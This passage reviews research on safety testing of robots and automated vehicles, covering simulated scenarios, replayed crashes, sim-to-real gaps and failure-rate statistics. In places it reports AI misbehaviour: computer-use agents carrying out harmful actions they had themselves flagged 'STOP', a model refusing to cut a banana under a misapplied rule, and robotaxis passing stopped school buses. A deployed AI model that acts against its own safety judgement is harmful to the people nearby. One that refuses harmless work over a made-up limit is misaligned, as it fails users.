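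Sermanet and colleagues give two examples from live demonstrations. In one, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items, which is plainly a mistake. In the other, it objected to cutting an egg because of the rule about living things. The researchers don't count this as an error, since some people object to eating eggs. Labeling one answer about the egg as correct would reflect the majority's taste more than any fact about safety.

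### From a correct judgement to a safe action

A model can recognise a danger and still plan badly. In *EmbodiSafety*, when GPT-6-astra correctly identified the risk and chose to proceed with safeguards, its next step or its safeguards were inadequate in 27.1% of sequences. *CAPSafe* (2026) finds a similar gap in household tasks. Strong models accurately spotted unsafe actions when given a detailed description of the surroundings, but still struggled to plan long tasks that were both safe and successful. The test used a text simulator, so the models didn't have to see the hazard or control a robot arm.

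A model may also act against its own judgement. The clearest evidence comes from *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, not robots. The agents carried out 18–51% of the harmful actions they had the chance to take. In 81–89% of those cases, the agent had answered "STOP" when asked separately whether to go ahead. Agents also recognised a harm less often when the crucial fact had appeared several screens earlier. Similarly, a robot may be less likely to recognise a danger to a child who has just walked out of its camera's view.

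*SayDo* (2026) tests this gap with robots, using eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding request is dangerous because of something in the scene. Each task comes in six settings, ranging from a chat to control of a robot, and the model gets the same information about the hazard in all of them. Each task also has a version without the hazard and a version with a safe way to do what the person wants, so the test can distinguish a reckless model from an overcautious one or one that can't find the safe option. Safety in chat did not predict safety in robot control. Eleven tasks cover few kinds of hazard, but the finding is a direct reason not to treat a high score on written questions as evidence of a robot's safety.

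The controller can also cause harm even when no language model has misjudged anything. In HazardArena, Chen and colleagues trained a real arm's controller on safe tasks only, then gave it safe and dangerous instructions that required the same movements. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, so the danger made little difference to what it did. After training that included refusals, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones, or 2 of 500 trials. The low completion rate alone doesn't prove that the arm refused, since an arm can also start a dangerous task and fail to finish it.

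A language model that supervises the controller could catch some of these cases. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. They don't say how often it failed. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

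## Recorded incidents replayed with a change, and what deployed vehicles did

Testers who start from a recorded incident don't have to argue that the hazard is realistic, because it occurred. They only have to work out how the changed version would have unfolded. Most of these records come from self-driving cars, which log what their sensors detect. Many of these cars now carry passengers, so outsiders can also see whether a problem recurs on the road after a company fixes it.

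### Rerunning the moments when a safety driver took over

When companies test self-driving cars on public roads, a safety driver usually sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. This prevents crashes but hides how the software would have coped alone. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulate what would have happened if the safety driver had not stepped in:

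1. Rerun the software. It starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, receives the recorded sensor data, and drives on for a few seconds.
2. Check for overlap. If the simulated car is ever in the same place at the same time as another road user in the recording, the two might have collided.
3. Model the reaction. The other road user was responding to the safety driver's actions, not the software's, so a model of human behaviour replaces the recorded path. The simulation counts a contact only if the two still touch.

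Schwall and colleagues give an example of why the third step matters. A Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the rerun, the software keeps slowing the Waymo car, and the car behind, which had no reason to brake in the recording, hits it. A real driver would probably have slowed down too.

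In the model, people react when events depart from what they expected, braking or swerving after a delay and within human limits. Waymo fitted the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes and has separate versions for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Each version gives a single response to a given situation, although real response times vary between people and from moment to moment.

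The third step runs only when the second finds an overlap, so it can remove contacts but not add them. For example, if a safety driver takes over and sounds the horn, and a merging driver pulls back, the merging driver's recorded path stays clear of the simulated car. The event then counts as harmless, even though the merging driver might have kept coming without the horn.

The data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact when simulated without the driver's intervention. Schwall and colleagues report 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that happened after a takeover, but they are counted in their simulated form because they would have been somewhat worse without it. Waymo's cars therefore had 20 real contacts,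 and the other 27 occurred only in simulation.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |

Safety drivers can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but they seem to have prevented nearly all the collisions with crossing and turning vehicles. Counting only real contacts would have made those collisions look like a minor problem. Five of the eight contacts violent enough to set off an airbag were also simulated, so conclusions about the worst events depend heavily on the model.

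In the head-on case, for example, a car came towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react and would have kept going. If the driver had swerved at the last moment, there might have been no collision.

Waymo reran each event with the software the car was using that day. A newer version would probably have done better, but Waymo had used these same events to improve it, so its results could have been misleading. The figures therefore describe only Waymo's software as it was in 2019.

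Schwall and colleagues write that such simulations "cannot definitively predict exactly what would have occurred". Some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and some takeovers that look harmless might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest giving each event a probability of contact instead of a single outcome, which would reflect the uncertainty better but be more complicated.

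They expect that none of the 47 contacts would have caused severe injuries, but say that 6.1 million miles is too little to draw conclusions about severe crashes. Even if every simulated outcome is right, no severe injuries in that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 2 million miles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) accordingly treats takeover simulation as one of several kinds of evidence, alongside hazard analysis and tests on chosen scenarios.

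### Putting the software into fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to show statistically that its cars prevent them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) start from past fatal crashes. They identified all 107 in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and could use 72. The others lacked records, involved unsuitable vehicles, or happened on roads that Waymo hadn't mapped or that had a speed limit above 45 mph.

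An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing how they would be used. Waymo's software then replaced one driver at a time. In 52 simulations it replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move started the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react to that move.

Software that drives more slowly than the original driver may avoid the crash just by arriving late, as in Peng and colleagues' tests. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the software's timing so that it would meet the other vehicle if neither reacted. They also started it far enough back to reach its normal speed before its sensors could detect the danger. The other vehicle never reacted, which usually makes the test harder because real drivers often brake or swerve before an impact.

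| Role of Waymo's software | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator (52 simulations) | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder (39 simulations) | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators was to be expected, and a failure would have been alarming. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic without a large enough gap, and software that obeys traffic rules does none of these things.

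The responder results are better evidence of the software's skill. The software avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without hard braking or swerving, often by slowing down early. In the four less severe crashes, a vehicle turned left across the software's path at the last moment. The impact speed in one of them fell from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the risk from 48% to 37%. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind.

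Scanlon and colleagues ran every simulation five times and kept the worst result. The results hardly differed between runs, but repeating a simulation doesn't reveal errors in the reconstruction it starts from. The reconstructions mostly leave out other traffic, which might have blocked the view, and the simulated sensors match the average performance of the real ones. Some of the avoided crashes were near misses, so a slightly different reconstruction could have ended in a crash. As far as the records show, all the roads were dry.

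Many of the original drivers were impaired, so outperforming them is a weak test. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one, comparing Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. In the 16 responder simulations that had required emergency action, the software prevented 12 crashes and the modelled human prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the modelled human reduced it by 84%. A difference of two crashes in 16 simulations is small, but the software had the lower injury risk in every case.

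Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real person is as consistently attentive as their model. The model also starts at the speed and position Waymo's software had reached when the danger appeared. The comparison therefore covers only the emergency reaction and does not test whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

### Searching around crash records

A replayed crash is a single version of events. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, uses crash records to decide where to search for others. The records cover 143 crashes between passenger cars in China from 2017 to 2023. Rear-end crashes were the most common, so the test has one car following another that slows down, with the Apollo software of the Chinese company Baidu driving the car behind. Each variant combines four numbers:

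- the speed of the car behind, from 9 to 16.5 m/s;
- the speed of the car in front, from 5.5 to 15.5 m/s;
- the distance between them, from 13.5 to 32.5 m;
- how hard the car in front brakes, from 0.05 to 1.85 m/s².

The ranges come from the reconstructed crashes after Zhou removed extreme values, and dividing the ranges into steps gives 60,480 variants. The search repeatedly changes one of the numbers and looks for untested variants nearby. It usually selects variants that bring the cars closer to a collision, but sometimes accepts a safer one to avoid getting stuck among similar crashes.

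With a budget of 11,000 tests, 23% of the search's tests ended in a crash, compared with 4.4% of random tests. Zhou reports that the search found 96.8% of the known crash variants and random testing found 25.1%, counting as known any variant that at least one of the four compared methods found. The total number of crash variants is unknown because nobody ran all 60,480 variants.

The reported coverage can be roughly corrected using the random tests, which sampled about 18% of all the variants and so should have found about 18% of the crashes. Their reported coverage of 25% therefore suggests that the four methods together found only about 73% of the crashes, and the new search about 70%. The new search still found nearly four times as many crashes as random testing, but it would have missed about 30% of them all, even though the space has only four dimensions.

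Zhou also fixed the weather as clear and the road as dry, although almost a third of the recorded crashes happened on wet, flooded or icy roads. The starting distances and speeds come from human drivers who crashed, and Apollo might never follow another car so closely. In the most extreme variant, Apollo starts 13.5 m behind a braking car and 11 m/s faster. A car that reacted within half a second and braked at 7 m/s² would need almost 20 m to avoid a collision, so not every counted crash was avoidable.

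### Hazards that crash records lack

Crash records contain hazards that human drivers failed to handle. They rarely include situations that people handle easily, even ones that would confuse a robot, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Hazards that only a robot creates can't appear in records of human crashes.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2021 study. They simulated crashes that humans start, not those that Waymo's software might start, and they expect that people may misread a self-driving car or behave differently around one. The three contacts with a pedestrian or cyclist in the takeover data may be examples. In each, the Waymo had just stopped in a way that the other person may not have expected.

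Replaying only human crashes can greatly overstate the software's safety benefit because it leaves out crashes the software would cause. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and the software would avoid 90 of them but cause 30 new ones. The replay would show a 90% reduction, but the number of crashes on the road would fall from 100 to 40, a 60% reduction.

A model that judges safety from crash records can mistake a lack of similar crashes for evidence that an action is safe. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model classify possible driving actions as unsafe, safe or reasonable. When they let it look up similar situations in driving logs and crash reports, the share of reasonable actions it recognised rose from 24% to 53%, but the share of unsafe actions it recognised fell from 72% to 50%. One cause was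 the small number of crash reports, because the model tended to treat an action as safe when no report resembled the scene.

More records help with hazards that someone has already encountered. For other hazards, testers need data from takeovers and incidents in the robot's own driving, or invented scenes like those the Waymo World Model generates. If they use invented scenes, they have to establish separately that the scenes are realistic.

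### Tempe: new software on an old recording

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to work out what the software had done.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so it relied on the safety driver, who had been looking down towards her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

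The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, since even from the road's speed limit of 45 mph, braking at a moderate 5 m/s² takes about 4 seconds. The software mishandled the detection, and Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber then changed the software extensively and applied the new version to the recorded event. The company told the NTSB that this version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking seconds before the impact.

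The comparison assumes that the recorded sensor data match what the new software would have received. That holds until the simulated car brakes. After that, it is further back than the real car was, and a simulator has to supply what its sensors would detect. This probably matters little here, because a car that brakes several seconds early has plenty of room. The replay is therefore good evidence that the new software could handle this recording.

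Uber's rerun of the crash with revised software is weak evidence about how that software would respond to other pedestrians, since the engineers knew exactly what had happened when they revised it. Schwall and colleagues avoided newer software in their own reruns for this reason. A more demanding test would have changed the scene, for example by removing the bicycle or having two people cross from the other side. Outsiders could check little of this, because the NTSB had the crash data but Uber supplied the rerun's result.

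The case also shows that local crash records can miss a hazard. The NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years of crash history for that stretch of road, although the city counted 66 pedestrians there on a single day. A tester who chose hazards from those records would have had no reason to include someone crossing there. Records from a larger area would have helped, since the Chandler crashes include several pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

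### Santa Monica: the car and a modelled human

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with no driver or passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV that hid her. She had minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also says that in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

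The statement doesn't name the model or give the human's starting speed. If the model is the attentive driver of Scanlon and colleagues, the simulated human was also driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared. In that case, the comparison shows that Waymo's software reacts faster than an attentive person, but not whether such a person would have driven past a queue of cars outside a school at that speed.

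The published speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. A car that brakes steadily over a fixed distance loses the same amount of squared speed whatever its starting speed, so

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{start}}^2 - k,$$

where, in mph, $k = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$ for Waymo's reaction and $k = 17^2 - 14^2 = 93$ for the modelled human's. If the girl had appeared at the same distance, the impact speeds would have been:

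| Starting speed | With Waymo's reaction | With the modelled human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
| 10 mph | stops in time | 3 mph |

The figures for 15 and 10 mph are upper limits, because a slower car also covers less ground before it starts to brake. A driver with the slower reaction time who had already slowed to 10 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo did, or not at all. The Waymo would have stopped in time if it had been going 15 mph.

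According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. The car's speed was within the limit. The AI Incident Database records that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, is asking more broadly whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school during drop-off hours, with children about. A comparison that assumes a human driver would have been going the same speed as the car can't answer that question.

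The NTSB has video from a school camera and from the car. Its preliminary report, released in March, confirms the 17 mph in Waymo's account but gives no impact speed and doesn't assess the modelled human driver. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by then. Nobody could repeat Waymo's calculation from the company's statement, because it leaves out how far away the girl was when she appeared and when the car and the modelled human each started to brake.

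### School buses: a fix in everyday use

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, after a media report that one of its cars had driven around such a bus in Atlanta on 22 September. The cars could slow down or stop correctly and then drive on too early, so the problem was not simply a failure to notice buses.

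Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles in November 2025 and formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. A recall for a software fault can consist of an update, so the cars don't have to go to a workshop. The incidents continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 of them and Atlanta's schools had documented nine. Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school.

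The NTSB has described one of the later incidents in detail. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB found that six vehicles in total passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

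A simulation of the driving software alone could easily miss this failure, because the software stopped the car and sent the right question. The car would pass if the simulation ended there or assumed a correct answer. The safety policy in this case included a person viewing the scene from another state, so a useful test would also vary what that person does. It could keep the bus and its signals the same and make the answer correct, wrong or late. A safe system would have to handle a wrong answer when its own cameras show flashing lights.

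Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added another Austin incident, on 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion in this inquiry, and the NTSB has not published a final report.

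Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public version of NHTSA's document hides the total. "Most" is also hard to interpret without dates and mileage. If the period after the update was longer, or Waymo had more cars on the road then, most incidents could have happened after the update even if each car had become safer.

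Early figures from Austin suggest that the update may have made the behaviour much rarer without ending it. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen incidents by late January, including at least four since the update. That would be about 20 in roughly the first three months of the school year and a handful in the next two, which included the winter holidays. Waymo said at the time that its performance had materially improved.

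Waymo's statements about the update describe its results on the road, but not how the company tested it before release. Schwall and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Waymo adds takeover events to a library of scenarios for testing later software, but that doesn't establish which bus scenarios it used for this update or whether the update passed them. The later incidents show that whatever checks Waymo ran before release did not ensure that the cars would stay stopped, but without those details they can't show that a particular test gave the wrong result. It is also unclear how many of the incidents had the original cause and how many involved a remote assistant, as the one on 12 January did.

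Cameras on Austin's buses record the violations, and the district reports them to the police, so this evidence doesn't depend on the company's own model as the reruns in Tempe and Santa Monica do. The cameras don't record how many buses the Waymos passed correctly, so they give a count of violations but not a failure rate. Waymo said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week and that it was confident they did better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Checking that would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met in the city.

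In November, Waymo said that it had received no citations since March 2026. If every violation led to a citation, that would be strong evidence of a low failure rate, because there are thousands of encounters a week, even allowing for the summer holidays. But a car that illegally passes a bus without a camera may never be cited, because there may be no record of it.

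## From results on generated scenarios to the physical robot in use

Results on generated scenarios can mislead for two reasons. The physical robot may behave differently from the simulated one in the same situation, and the situations in the test may differ from those the robot meets in use.

### The same tests in simulation and on hardware

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reported an early comparison at the GoMentum test site in California. A car running Apollo, the Baidu software that Zhou also tested, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, hesitating partway. The researchers varied how long the dummy waited before setting off (7 to 15 s), how far it went before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long it hesitated (1 to 3 s).

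They called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the dummy, which leaves about 40 cm at the front bumper. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

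Fremont and colleagues calculate from this that 62.5% of track runs were unsafe when the simulated test was unsafe (5 of 8), and 93.3% were safe when the simulated test was safe (14 of 15). If the runs were independent, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 91% for the unsafe tests and from 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulator did help to find dangerous tests. But repeated runs of one test have a lot in common, and seven tests of one manoeuvre are far too few to give a transfer rate that applies elsewhere.

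Even if 93.3% of the tests that pass in simulation are also safe on the track, simulation can miss more dangerous tests than it finds, because so few tests fail in simulation. If the two percentages held for all 1,294 simulated tests, about 16 of the 26 unsafe ones would be dangerous on the track, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 safe ones. This overstates the problem, since two thirds of the safe track runs came from tests close to unsafe ones.

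Results also varied between track runs of the same test. In one test, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs, partly because somebody had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. But when the researchers repeated the simulation using measurements from the track, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one. They suspect that the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

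In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) found the opposite pattern with a small rover that steers along a track by camera. They added patches of noise to the camera images and counted a run as a failure if the rover left the track. They simulated each of 60 noise patterns twice and compared both results with the physical rover's. Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) matched a physical failure. Of the 59 simulated passes, only 31 (53%) matched a physical pass.

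The physical rover failed with 43 of the 60 patterns (72%), so a simulated pass lowered the chance of a physical failure only from 72% to 47%. Simulator errors may not be the only reason the rover failed on patterns it had passed in simulation. The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical one was a U-shape with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues used different shapes to test whether their noise patterns would work on more than one track, but this makes it impossible to separate simulator errors from the effect of a harder track.

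The share of passes that transfer depends on the simulator, how often the physical robot fails, and which tests the researchers select. A tester therefore can't apply the 93% from GoMentum or the 53% from the rover to another robot.

### Success rates transfer better than violation rates

Several recent simulators predict success rates well for robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on picking tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 on general tasks and 0.84 when precision tasks are included.

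A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't mean that the rates are equal. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies succeeded in 50% and 55% of real trials but 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones. Behaviour can also differ even when the rates are equal. On one task in *X2Real*, the robot succeeded in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot put down a bowl and a spoon at the first try, whereas in simulation policies often made up for errors by trying again. This difference hardly matters for task success, but every extra attempt is another chance to hit somebody's hand.

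Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, compared safety directly. They wrote formal safety rules for household tasks, so that a robot which opens a drawer but knocks over an object on the way completes the task and still breaks a rule. Among policies that they had trained on safe demonstrations, 6–21% of successful simulated runs broke a rule. They then ran three policies on two tasks, in the original scene and with changes to the target object or its position, both in simulation and on a physical arm. This gave twelve pairs of rates, each based on 30 simulated and 30 real runs:

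| What they measured | Correlation between simulation and reality |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Task success without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Breaking a rule | 0.09 |

The simulator predicted which policy would do best, but its violation rates had almost no relation to the real ones. With only twelve pairs, the true correlation for violations could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Factors other than bad physics could also have lowered the correlation, since a program judged the simulated runs, a person judged the real ones, and the scenes matched only approximately. In the main simulated tests, no policy broke a rule on one of the two tasks, which may have left little variation to compare. The individual unsafe behaviours did recur on the real arm, including opening the drawer only after knocking something over. Simulated violations are therefore worth investigating, even though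 their rate is a poor estimate of the real rate.

Few other studies make this comparison. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. A simulator can produce very realistic camera images and still get the number of crashes wrong, but only 34 of the studies report a safety outcome, such as the collision rate, while 107 compare sensor data or what the software perceives.

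One obstacle is that real tests of dangerous situations are themselves dangerous. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. The researchers used simulation to find the least risky conditions for a real attempt, then drove the car under those conditions, at about 6 m/s. Comparing the real and simulated turns exposed a fault in the simulator, whose errors in sideways acceleration and roll were inconsistent with each other. But even perfect agreement at 6 m/s would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for a faster turn that might roll the car over.

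### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

If a simulator is wrong in a consistent way, testers can measure the error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. They run a small number of scenes both in simulation and on the real robot, and many more in simulation only. One version of their estimate of the real success rate is

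$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i),$$

where the left-hand sum averages the results $f_j$ of $N$ simulations and the right-hand sum is the correction. It averages the difference between the real result $Y_i$ and the simulated result $f_i$ over the $n$ paired scenes.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated kitchens, and the tester also has 50 paired kitchens with these results:

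| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 34 | 7 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 8 |

In the paired kitchens, the robot succeeded 41 times in simulation (82%) and 35 times in reality (70%). The correction is −12 percentage points, so the estimate is 68%. Its standard error is 5.5 points, compared with 6.5 for the 50 real trials alone. The tester would need about 68 real trials to get the same precision without simulation.

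The method saves trials only if the simulator predicts which individual scenes will go wrong. If the simulated and real results in this example were unrelated, the differences between them would vary more than the real results do, and the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the real trials alone.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on two policies that pick up toy food and other small objects, using 60 paired objects or scenes for each policy. For one policy, the paired results had a correlation of 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, reducing the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For the other, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

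Dropping one of the second policy's four starting positions lowered the correlation from 0.59 to −0.05, which eliminated the savings. That position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality, and this one easy distinction had produced most of the apparent agreement. The simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences between objects. High correlations in other comparisons may also come from a few obviously hard conditions or obviously bad policies.

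The confidence interval's guarantee holds only if all the scenes are drawn independently from the same distribution. In practice, Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from a separate collection, after removing types with no counterpart among the real objects. They acknowledge that no large collection of matched real and simulated objects exists. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies a related method to driving, where pairs are easier to get because each recorded event can be recreated in simulation.

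A few real trials can't correct a simulator that misses rare accidents. If a robot injures someone in 1 of 1,000 uses and the simulator never produces that injury, there is a 94% chance that 60 real trials won't either, and the measured correction will be zero.

### A failure rate over variants and a failure rate in use

Even a perfect simulator gives the failure rate only for the mix of scenarios in the test. Suppose a car fails in 1 of 10,000 runs on dry roads and 1 of 20 on wet roads. Its overall failure rate is

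$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{dry}) \times 0.0001 + P(\text{wet}) \times 0.05.$$

| Share of wet runs | Failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 25 |

A tester who makes half of the variants wet will measure 25 failures per 1,000 variants, although the same car would have only 1.1 failures per 1,000 drives where 2% of drives are wet. Both figures are correct, and the larger one is useful for comparing two versions of the software on wet roads. But an insurer who used it as the failure rate in actual use would overestimate the risk more than twentyfold.

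Because failures are so rare in ordinary use, testers still have a good reason to include more dangerous conditions than the robot will usually meet. Importance sampling allows a tester to do this and still estimate the rate in use. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ with plenty of danger in it, then weights each failure by how much more or less often that scenario occurs in use:

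$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

$F(x_i)$ is 1 if the robot fails in scenario $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the scenario's probability in use, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test.

If half of the test roads are wet but only 2% of real ones are, a wet run has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and a dry run a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. In 1,000 wet and 1,000 dry runs, the tester can expect about 50 wet failures and most likely no dry ones. The estimate is then 50 × 0.04/2,000, or 1.0 failures per 1,000 runs, close to the true 1.1. The tester needs about 19,000 runs this way to get the standard error down to 10% of the true rate, compared with about 91,000 when sampling roads as they occur in use.

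The large weight on dry runs is a weakness, because a single dry failure among the 2,000 runs would raise the estimate from 1.0 to 2.0 per 1,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by always including some scenarios from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

The test distribution also has to cover every kind of failure, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states explicitly. Methods that use earlier runs to decide where to look for failures can violate this condition without any warning. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) constructs a problem with three separate failure regions. An existing method misses one of them and gives a biased failure probability. In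 a driving test, such a method might find crashes on wet roads, concentrate on those, and never sample scenarios where low sun blinds the camera.

### When nobody knows the weights

Weather records show how often roads are wet, but nobody has comparable records of how often a person reaches for the object a household robot is about to grab, or how often a child runs past while the robot is holding a can. Without those frequencies, the tester has to guess $p$, and running more simulations won't correct a bad guess. If 10% of real roads are wet and the tester assumed 2%, the estimate will be too low by a factor of almost five.

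Badithela and colleagues say that real trials remain the standard for judging robots partly because a badly modelled distribution of real environments biases any guarantee based on importance sampling.

With edited images and generated video, $q$ is often unknown as well. A tester who prompts an image editor for "a person close to the table" doesn't know how likely the editor was to produce that particular person in that position, and throwing out the least realistic pictures changes the distribution again. The adaptive searches described earlier have a similar problem. A search could record the probability of choosing each scenario, but if it only saves a list of the crashes it found, the weights can't be calculated.

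A tester can still report separate failure rates for each condition, such as 1 in 10,000 on dry roads and 1 in 20 on wet ones. Anyone who later learns how often roads are wet in a particular city can combine these rates into an overall rate for that city, which a single average over all variants would not allow.

### What 1,000 passes support

A robot that fails in a share $p$ of variants passes all $n$ independent ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 variants, this probability is 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. If a robot passes all 1,000, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

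This limit applies only to the distribution the generator draws from. If the generator makes only dry roads, the car in the earlier example has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 variants, even though it fails in 1 of every 20 runs on wet roads. The limit also covers only failures that the simulator reproduces. If the simulator reproduces two thirds of real failures, as it did for the rover, the limit for real failures rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. If it never reproduces a certain kind of failure, passing more variants gives no information about that kind.

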